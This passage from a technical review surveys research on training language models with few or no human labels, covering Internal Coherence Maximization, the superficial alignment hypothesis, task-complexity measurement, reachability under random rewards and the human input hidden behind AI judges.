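where α is a weight, usually 50. At that weight the penalty is weak. Raising the probability of one label from 50 to 90 percent adds about 29 to the score, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly, by trying every consistent way to label the two items and keeping the best.

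Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of statements. In the first pair, one statement is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares hacking unit tests (automatic checks on a program) with writing correct code in the same way. Only one statement in each pair can be true, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. Two of these are mixed, such as the one that favours both honesty and hacking, so the labels of one pair are a poor guide to the other. The other two are exact opposites, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and hacking. Both are logically consistent, but the model already associates "harmless" with honesty, so the first gets the higher score. This prior resolves the kind of ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which reversing every sign explains the data equally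 well.

With 2,560 items, there are far too many possible labellings to check them all, so ICM searches for a good one. It begins with a few items, often eight, labelled at random. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and recalculates U. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. ICM is therefore more likely to accept a drop in U early in the search, which can help it escape a bad start. Labelling took two to four steps per item on average.

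*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects methods of this kind to the theory of priors. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours, so the most coherent labelling is also the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model. ICM's score only approximates this, because it uses the probability of each label given all the others, whereas a joint probability uses the probability of each label given the earlier ones. Roughly, then, ICM only finds the labelling with the highest prior, so it should work when the target is the starting model's first guess.

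### Results against true and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models, using 2,000 to 2,600 training items per task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model judged whether a solution was correct. On TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On Alpaca, it picked the more helpful and harmless of two answers to a user's request. The table shows accuracy in percent.

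| Task | Before training | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (true labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (true labels) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |

Each Alpaca training label came from one annotator, while the test used the majority view of four. ICM therefore beat the judgements of individual annotators, and consensus labels might have done better.

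On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached 79.7 percent accuracy, compared with 80.5 percent using true labels. Five people hired for the same task reached about 60 percent, so the model was already more accurate than the people who might have labeled its data.

The researchers also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. For the first, a version of ICM adapted to long texts labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on those labels guided the reinforcement learning. The second used a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Another reward model, from the production of Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants. Their average scores were equal, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

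The reward model tests showed more clearly what the human labels contributed. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on ICM labels for 5,000 pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 percent, but on average did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two hard parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 percent. A team with only 512 human labels could have concluded that human input was useless.

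### Why the model's own labels work

Models can often learn from partly wrong labels, so Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy alone explains how well ICM's labels work. They made sets of randomly corrupted labels with the same accuracy as ICM's, and these did substantially worse as examples in a prompt. The corrupted labels did worse even though they contain information from outside the model, while the only outside information in ICM's labels comes from the consistency rules. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are more useful because they agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.

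Part of the improvement came simply from making the task and the answer format clearer, which examples can do even when their labels are wrong. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between the starting model's score and its score with many examples that had true labels. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the score within a point of the result with true labels. The researchers also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which had probably lowered the scores before training.

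Shrivastava and colleagues then tried a method similar to ICM that needs less compute. The model labels examples, the researchers remove contradictions, and the model uses the results as a prompt for labelling more. This closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap. But these results held only for small training sets. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, true labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the methods without labels mostly did not improve, and some fell almost to chance. They did not test ICM at that size. When they ran its published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent, and other researchers told them they had seen similar problems.

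### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and the researchers defined that poem as the better one. They asked only which poem was better in their instructions. ICM, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did no better than guessing.

ICM did poorly on the poem task, even though the rule takes a few words to state and a one-line program can apply it. It did well at judging which answer is more helpful and harmless, a task for which nobody has a comparably short rule. Success without labels therefore doesn't depend on how simple the target is. The two tasks differ in whether the target is salient, meaning that the model already connects it with the question. Pretraining text contains a lot about helpful answers, but gives no reason to think that a good poem must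 mention the sun.

A few labels would probably be enough to teach the rule, since by the counting argument as few as ten comparisons could pick out the word that matters from 1,000 equally likely ones. A very simple target can therefore need some labels while a more complicated one needs none, so ranking objectives by how many labels they need could give the wrong order of complexity. The test works like a small arbitrary-target control, though it covers only one rule, which the researchers chose because it would fail. It shows that learning helpfulness without labels is no evidence that helpfulness is simple, but it does not show that helpfulness is complex.

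Later work gives less artificial examples. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. On everyday questions, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, ICM raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 67 to 96 percent. On "utilitarian" questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 49 to 60 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the complexity of reasoning about outcomes. But choosing the more pleasant of two experiences does not seem much more complex than judging right and wrong, and judgements like the everyday ones may have been more common in the pretraining data. Some of the test items may also have been in that data, since ETHICS dates from 2021 and takes some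 cases from Reddit.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), a model saw opinion survey questions labelled with a particular group's usual answers and predicted that group's answers to other questions. Averaged over 13 countries, the model was right 71.7 percent of the time with ICM labels and 71.2 percent with true ones. For American political affiliations, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 percent. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the equal-accuracy control, and the model scored about 8 points lower with the corrupted labels than with ICM's on both surveys.

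The averages hid large differences between countries. ICM's labels helped considerably for Turkey and Jordan but not significantly for Nigeria. The researchers then supplied one true answer in each of four test runs for Nigeria, on the question where the model was least certain. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70 percent, but reached only 42 percent when they picked the question at random. Nigerian opinion is presumably no more complex than Jordanian opinion, so the need for labels must have come from the model or the search. Mahbub and colleagues blame sparse pretraining data, but that can hardly explain why Britain was also among the three countries with the lowest scores. All these runs used the same random seed, so chance in the search may have played a part.

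### Contamination and a leaking rule

Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's pretraining data, but they give four reasons to worry less about contamination. The starting models scored close to chance. The researchers had turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, a different format from the published one. Other researchers had found that random rewards improved Qwen models but not Llama. And the preference pairs for the Claude assistant were not in Claude's pretraining data.

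The last reason is the strongest, though it covers only that experiment. The first is weak because a model can have memorised an answer and still fail to give it when the prompt is poor, and random examples in the prompt raised the scores a lot.

TruthfulQA also has a more direct leak, which Shrivastava and colleagues describe. The consistency rule for this dataset requires two answers to the same question to share a label if their true labels match, and to have different labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the listed answers include London, Rome and Moscow, all of which are wrong. The rule therefore requires ICM to give all three the same label. Because the answers contradict each other, the model can easily guess that the label is "false". The score of 90.9 percent is therefore not strictly a result without labels.

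Ruling out contamination completely would not remove leakage in the broader sense. ICM depends on that leakage because it can only bring out concepts that the model learned from human writing. People also choose the task, word the question and write the consistency rules.

### Less convenient data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were idealised because their datasets contained nothing more salient than the truth, had roughly equal numbers of true and false items, and included only questions with definite answers. They built datasets that lack these advantages and tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models. They replaced ICM with the less compute-intensive method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. They also used linear probes, which calculate a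 truth score from a model's internal activity. Some probes used no labels, while others were trained on labelled examples of an easy task, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that they would also work on harder tasks.

In the first challenge, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect GSM8K solution, and the researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The effect seems to depend on how salient the distraction is to the model.

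Asking a clear question often did not help. LIAR is a set of political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The model could presumably recognise accuracy, but political leaning was more salient. In the poem task, by contrast, the target was not salient enough to find. A few labels might be valuable in a case like LIAR, even if they convey very little, because they could show which concept the researchers meant.

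The second challenge was unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0 to 100 percent. When every solution was correct, the two main kinds of unsupervised probe did significantly worse than with a balanced set. To the researchers' surprise, the probes did as well as with a balanced set, or better, when every solution was wrong. Imbalance does not always do harm, but a balanced set is still a hidden advantage, because assembling one requires the true labels.

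The third dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for the maths solutions, and X is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. The measure is 50 percent if a method treats the two kinds of item alike, and approaches 100 percent if the political scores cluster in the middle. Some methods were good at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones, with a better than 80 percent chance of getting a random pair in the right order. Yet none of the methods without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60 percent. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of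 the work, the researchers add that the relabelling method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A probe trained on true labels, with a target of one half for the opinions, handled both kinds of item well.

The researchers tried two remedies. One combined unsupervised training with labels from the easy task, and the other pooled 128 or 256 probes in case some had found the right concept. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. Pooled probes based on the main directions of variation in the model's activity avoided the political distraction in LIAR. They failed on a similar test with online comments, where the prompt asked about sexual explicitness but most methods detected toxicity instead. Nothing they tried fixed the overconfidence on political opinions.

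Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic, especially the mixture of maths and politics, and they did not test fine-tuning. But their results show that matching true labels on GSM8K is weak evidence of how a method will perform on tasks where a misleading concept is more prominent. Failures on those tasks would also be hard to notice in practice, because people are most likely to use these methods when they have no true labels to check against.

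### Reward models from raw web text

ICM brings out concepts that a model already has. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave reward models new information from ordinary web pages about mathematics. They cut the text into passages and split each into a 512-token beginning and a 1,024-token continuation. The reward model learned to score the true continuation above continuations from other passages, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as for human comparisons. This provided millions of tokens' worth of comparisons without any annotator.

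After training on 11 million tokens, a model based on Llama 3.2 3B had gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Gains reached 16.1 points on maths and 5.4 on safety. Maths pages contain little about refusing dangerous requests, so the safety gain may come from a general skill, such as noticing whether a reply fits its prompt. The score rose steadily with the amount of text, without any labels. The average gain shrank to 0.8 points when Fan and colleagues allowed splits only between sentences, probably because the wrong continuations then came from less similar passages and were easier to reject.

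They next used a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to train two Llama policies with GRPO. The table shows the policies' accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. The last row is for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which was trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
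| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |

The second row is a control that uses the same Qwen model before any training on web text, with a randomly initialised reward output. For the smaller policy on MATH, this untrained reward model produced 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained. The web text accounts for the other 2.1 points, and the curated preference pairs would have added 1.9 more. Without the control, all 15.2 points would have seemed to come from the web text.

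The untrained reward model's random output still draws on everything Qwen learned earlier, including from instruction training, so the model is not a true zero-information control. But the result resembles those of the random-reward experiments. On MATH, the larger policy gained only 1.4 points with the web-trained reward model but 4.2 with Skywork's, so the curated pairs contained useful information that the maths pages did not supply.

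## Measurements of what the starting model already contains

The experiments without labels suggest that a starting model can already hold much of what a test measures. Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the best-known general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA* (2023). They suggested that a language model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If they are right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

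### A thousand written answers

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers. Examples averaged about 750 tokens, so each could convey far more than the single bit in a comparison. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 percent.

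The researchers also produced something close to a label-ablation curve. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on increasing numbers of filtered Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the results for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many examples did not raise the grade. This grading method could detect some differences, since a model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher than one trained on unfiltered answers.

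But the test contained only single questions. In ten live conversations, adding 30 training dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45 to 76 percent and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues took this as further support for their hypothesis, because so few examples brought out the skill. It also shows the limits of the flat curve, which only tracked how adding more examples of one kind affected scores on a test that left out conversation.

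Two years later, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to mathematics. Its model, fine-tuned on 817 difficult problems with detailed solutions, scored 57.1 percent on AIME and 94.8 percent on MATH. Earlier fine-tuned models had reached 6.5 and 59.2 percent with about a hundred times as many examples.

Ye and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed depends on how much the model already knows and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, and that the complexity of the task sets no limit of its own. As evidence that models now know more, they point out that Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice the whole training set of Llama 2. Their explanation is plausible, but a high score on competition mathematics after 817 examples can't establish it, since a simple task would also need few examples.

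### Tasks on which more examples help

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence came mainly from chat, where a judge compares two answers and style matters a lot. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples per task and tested them on mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that require several facts. The score P rose roughly as a power of the number of examples D:

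P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. The mathematics curve had a similar shape on GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, so memorised test items probably don't explain the rise.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes on two of the tasks. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept decreasing as the number of examples grew.

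In another experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 percent of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24 percent of the time. On the questions that require several facts, GPT-4o's preferences agreed with accuracy. So a flat curve based on a judge's preferences could hide a large difference in ability, at least in mathematics.

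The rising curves show that the later examples contained something useful, but not that those examples created a new ability. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that a model may instead have learned to apply what it already knew. Whether that counts as learning a "capability" depends partly on definitions that the original hypothesis did not give.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the disputed words with a number of bits. In their definition, a task T has a set of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

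C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P ≥ δ }

This program has to contain everything it uses. A program that solves school mathematics problems would need to handle English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program when the program can also read the weights θ of a model, at no cost:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

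The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ).

The poem task and the helpfulness task from the experiments without labels show why both quantities matter. Both complexities are low for the poem task because its rule is very short, so the model contributes almost nothing. Judging helpfulness probably takes a long program without a pretrained model and a short one with it. The two tasks could therefore have the same low conditional complexity, even though the model probably contributes much more to judging helpfulness.

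### Three ways to build a short program

No method can calculate these complexities for every task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore wrote programs that work and measured them, since the length of any working program is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. They counted the Python script and any data it loads, but not the standard software libraries. They built the programs in three ways:

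- Some programs contain a prompt, with solved examples and sometimes instructions, which they place before each question. The model's weights stay the same.
- Others contain a set of training examples. The program fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions. Experiments like LIMA, LIMO and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which also adapted a model with little data, fit this pattern.
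- The rest contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers had found by training on the full dataset.

The researchers shortened the first two kinds by compressing the text with the model's own predictions. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The same worked example therefore takes fewer bits with a model that assigns it a higher probability.

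The experiments used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion), all taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Before adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 percent. Much of that length is ordinary code. The script for a program with a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself, so if this program was of that kind, the prompt added only about 650 bits. On translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

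Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single photograph in a common image dataset. The last six points took about 275 times as many bits as the entire first program, and even longer programs improved the score little. This largely settles the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can bring out most of a model's performance, but the rest may need much more information, so how much adaptation adds depends on the chosen δ.

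### Post-training and the missing bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 25 million bits on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that can be checked automatically. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits did little to improve either score, and the best scores were higher.

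Post-training put the missing bits into the weights, and the definition doesn't count information that a program reads from the weights. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, and for both models the mix included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the fall in bits, so they repeated the comparison on two other tasks. Earlier training can flatten a label-ablation curve in the same way, as training on forum votes did in the WorldPM experiments.

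Before post-training, SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off only with programs of about 50 billion bits. A program that size can store a complete copy of the model, since 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 48 billion bits. If it contains the adapted model, it does not need θ. The measured upper limit at that score therefore gives no evidence that the starting model made the task any simpler.

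### What the program lengths leave open

The study measured upper limits on C(T_δ | θ) and did not measure C(T_δ) at all, so it has no figure for the information that a model holds about a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove two inequalities that show how wide the gap is:

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant

Here K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the model's weights. The first inequality holds because a program can ignore the model, and the second because a program can include the model's weights. Olmo 3 32B takes up about 400 billion bits after ordinary file compression, so the complexity of scoring 72.2 percent on GSM8K could be anything from less than 4,358 bits to roughly 400 billion. The 4,358-bit program is equally compatible with a simple task and with a complex task that the model had mostly learned.

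Tests on untrained models make the simple reading less likely. A randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B adapted with the same methods scored at most 1.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 percent for the pretrained version. If a few thousand bits were enough without a pretrained model, one might hope training would find a program that scores higher than 1.1 percent. But a failed search doesn't prove that no short program exists. For example, a small network could not learn ten-bit parity from 100,000 examples, even though a very short program computes it.

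The untrained model also scored 26.6 percent on IFEval. The test includes rules such as avoiding commas, which a model can satisfy without understanding the request, so the lowest realistic score is well above zero.

A second limitation, which matters more for label counts, is that the measurement covers only the finished program and leaves out the data and effort used to find it. The search for an adapter that takes few bits to store could use all 395,000 examples in the study's GSM8K training set. Finding a short program can therefore take many labels as well as a lot of computing.

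A high score from few labels is safer to interpret, because it guarantees that a fairly short program can reach that score from that starting model. By the counting argument, 100 comparisons add only 100 bits to a program that already contains the answer pairs and the training script.

### Reachability

A program's length does not show how readily ordinary training would find it. Mao and colleagues, whose arithmetic results bear on the dispute over random rewards, study this more practical question. They define a model's reachability as the highest average score that an allowed kind of training can produce within a budget B:

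Reach_B(θ) = max over A of E[ J(A_B(θ)) ]

In this formula, A is a training procedure, A_B(θ) is the model it produces from θ, J is the test score, and E averages over the random choices made in training. Subtracting the current score J(θ) gives the reachable improvement.

What a model can do without being told the answers depends on which procedures are allowed. Mao and colleagues allow only those that receive no information about which answers are correct, such as training with rewards decided by coin toss. They prove that swapping the answer key for any other would leave the distribution of these training runs unchanged, so the rewards cannot have taught the model the answers. Because this training is an allowed procedure, its average gain is a lower limit on the reachable improvement.

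Mao and colleagues applied this test to published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, copies of the model saved during training. In each run, they trained a checkpoint for 500 steps on generated arithmetic problems and evaluated it on 200 other problems. They describe three stages, and the table gives an example of each. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over four runs for true rewards and eight for random rewards.

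| Checkpoint | Starting score | Gain, true rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Mid-training (5 billion more) | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

Results at the third stage varied widely between runs. Four of the eight random-reward runs at that checkpoint ended between 59 and 77.5 percent, and the other four ended at 17.5 percent or below. The average gain exceeded 10 points at three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints and was negative at four. During mid-training, the developers added a curated mix that included GSM-style problems and the GSM8K training set, so the change in response may come from practice on this kind of problem.

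Two checkpoints from earlier in pretraining make a cleaner comparison, because both started at 3.5 percent. After four runs of true-reward training each, the checkpoint at 462 billion tokens averaged 5.3 percent, with a best run of 8.5 percent, and the one at 839 billion averaged 31.1 percent, with a best run of 55 percent. The later checkpoint did better in all four paired runs, but four pairs are too few to rule out chance at the usual significance threshold.

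If the difference is real, a model's starting score is a poor guide to how well it can use labels. A team that trained only the earlier checkpoint might see scores stay near the floor and blame the labels or the difficulty of arithmetic. Random rewards left both checkpoints at an average of 3.0 percent, so they did not reveal the difference either. The later checkpoint seems to have become better prepared to learn from correct rewards, but still unable to improve on its own.

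### The same answers, given to two learners

Checkpoints normally train on their own answers, so a better model also gets better training data. Mao and colleagues removed this difference by recording answers from two frozen checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training. They assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both checkpoints on each set, so both saw the same answers with the same rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

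| Source of the answers | Learner | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training model gained more on average from both sets, and the training used no clipping, so neither clipping nor the quality of the answers can explain the gap between learners. The evidence is weaker than the best scores suggest, because only one of six preplanned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, both models trained on the pretraining model's answers, and the mid-training model's score changed more, whether up or down.

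The scoring is also a problem because these models sometimes finish a solution and then invent another question, and the scorer may pick up a number from the invented part. When Mao and colleagues counted only the text before any new question, the pretraining model started at 41.5 percent and the mid-training model at 14.5, reversing their original order. Random rewards then lowered the pretraining model's average to 28.8 or 21.2 percent, depending on the answers used, and raised the mid-training model's to 38.4 or 39.3, still below the pretraining model's starting score. The researchers had not validated this second scorer, but the reversal makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from arithmetic and how much from a change in how the model ends its answers.

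### Prompts made of random tokens

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions in the training prompts with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, while the other made the whole prompt random. They started with the checkpoint that had scored 20.5 percent, from 50 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained 32 copies of it on each version with random rewards and tested them on real problems.

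With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5 percent, but the average was 17.5 percent, below the starting score. Four runs gained more than 10 points, while eight fell to 5 percent or less. Without the instruction, every run ended between 14.5 and 23 percent, with an average of 20.4 percent.

The difference in how much the scores moved is statistically very strong, but there is no good evidence that the instruction made improvement more likely. The instruction seems to direct random training towards the behaviour the model uses for mathematics, which the training can then strengthen or damage. In the same experiment on two other models, with the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 44.3 to 50.8 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 25.5 to 16.6 percent.

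### Best runs and averages

Choosing the 68.5 percent run out of 32 requires the test answers, so that score doesn't count as a result obtained without correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that picking one of N runs can add at most log₂ N bits of information about the answer key, which is five bits for 32 runs and three for eight. Here, five bits are enough to separate a model that solves two thirds of the problems from one that solves none. Reachability is defined as an expected score, so the average across runs is the right figure for it.

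The best run is the one to use for measuring task complexity, because task complexity is defined by the shortest program that works. That program can include the number of the best run, repeat its training and then answer the questions. Naming one run out of 32 takes five bits, and the rest of the program is mostly the training script. The experiment therefore shows that a short program can take this checkpoint to about 68.5 percent and that random-reward training usually makes it slightly worse.

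This difference matters when a label-ablation curve is flat. Suppose ten labels take a model to the same high score as 10,000. The conditional complexity at that score must be fairly low. Reachability also compares the result with training that has no access to the answers. If random rewards produce the same score on average, the labels contributed little, but if random rewards leave the model near its starting point, as they did with OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, the ten labels mattered, even if they conveyed only a few bits. Neither result would show that the objective is simple, because both measures take the trained weights as given.

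## Human input that the label count leaves out

The horizontal axis of a label-ablation curve usually measures only one kind of human input, most often comparisons. People also write instructions, choose prompts, tune settings and train the models that act as judges. A team can therefore cut its label count by 90% without cutting its total human input by nearly as much.

### Instructions, criteria and examples

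In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle. Lambert explains that people write the principles and that the model's choices replace human comparisons in RLHF. The count of human comparisons can therefore fall to zero even though people still specify what a good answer is like by writing the principles.

In *ClinAlign* (2026), clinicians selected, edited and extended grading criteria that a language model had drafted for 7,034 examples. The project also produced 119 reusable principles. A list of criteria can convey far more than the single bit in a comparison, so counting each list as one label would understate the clinicians' contribution.

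Written instructions also matter in content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) reports that labelling with a language model cut operating costs more than tenfold compared with human review. Experts still reviewed the prompts, and the system's labels were continually checked against a set of trusted answers. Example judgements are easy to overlook too, such as the roughly 50 that Ziegler and colleagues gave their labellers to study.

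### Judges that learned from people

An AI judge trained on human comparisons is a store of human judgement, so its labels still depend on the judgements it learned from.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on fewer than 20,000 choices between answers and matched a standard method that used 200,000. A reward model, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, made these choices in place of people and also scored the finished policies. Neither label count includes the human judgements used to train the reward model, or the work of assembling the 202,000 prompts, which came from an internal post-training collection.

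By the counting argument, 20,000 choices convey at most 20,000 bits, whoever makes them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn a lot about this judge's preferences from fairly few questions, but it doesn't show how many human judgements it took to create the judge.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Some reductions in labels do reduce the human input needed. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the policy generates 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer would win in every possible pair, and the algorithm selects for labeling the pair on which their predictions vary most. When the prompt asks for a comment's sentiment, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would be nearly useless, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative. A human annotator's time would also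 be better used on the second pair.

Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method took all its answers from the starting model, while the new one kept updating the policy and collected choices between its latest answers. Even with randomly chosen pairs, this updating did much better than the standard method. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but that projection extends the fitted curves far beyond the data.

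A 2025 Google Research blog post announced a 10,000-fold reduction in training data for recognising unsafe advertisements, according to thenote.app's summary, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. According to another summary with the same title, by joejoe1313 (2025), a language model labels a large pool of examples, clustering finds the ones near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and experts label only those. A 3.25-billion-parameter model trained with 250 to 450 expert labels agreed with experts 55 to 65 percent better than when it was trained with about 100,000 crowd labels.

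Replacing 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert labels is a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The 10,000-fold figure refers to production systems. The comparison changed who gave the labels and which items they labelled, as well as the number of labels, so it does not show that 450 expert labels are as good as 100,000 expert labels. If crowd workers understood the advertising rules differently from the experts, more crowd labels would not have fixed the problem. The team also measured agreement with experts after each round, which requires expert labels too.

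### AI labels with human corrections

*RLTHF* has an AI judge label every pair and asks people to correct the labels most likely to be wrong. The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training comparisons, and on 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, reads a task description and written criteria, then picks the better answer in each pair.
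2. A reward model learns from these labels. The researchers rank the pairs by how far it scores GPT-4o's choice above the other answer.
3. A large gap suggests that GPT-4o was right, and a small or negative one suggests a hard pair or a mistake. In each round, people label some of the doubtful pairs, about 1 percent of the full dataset. Where the reward model disagrees most strongly with GPT-4o, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
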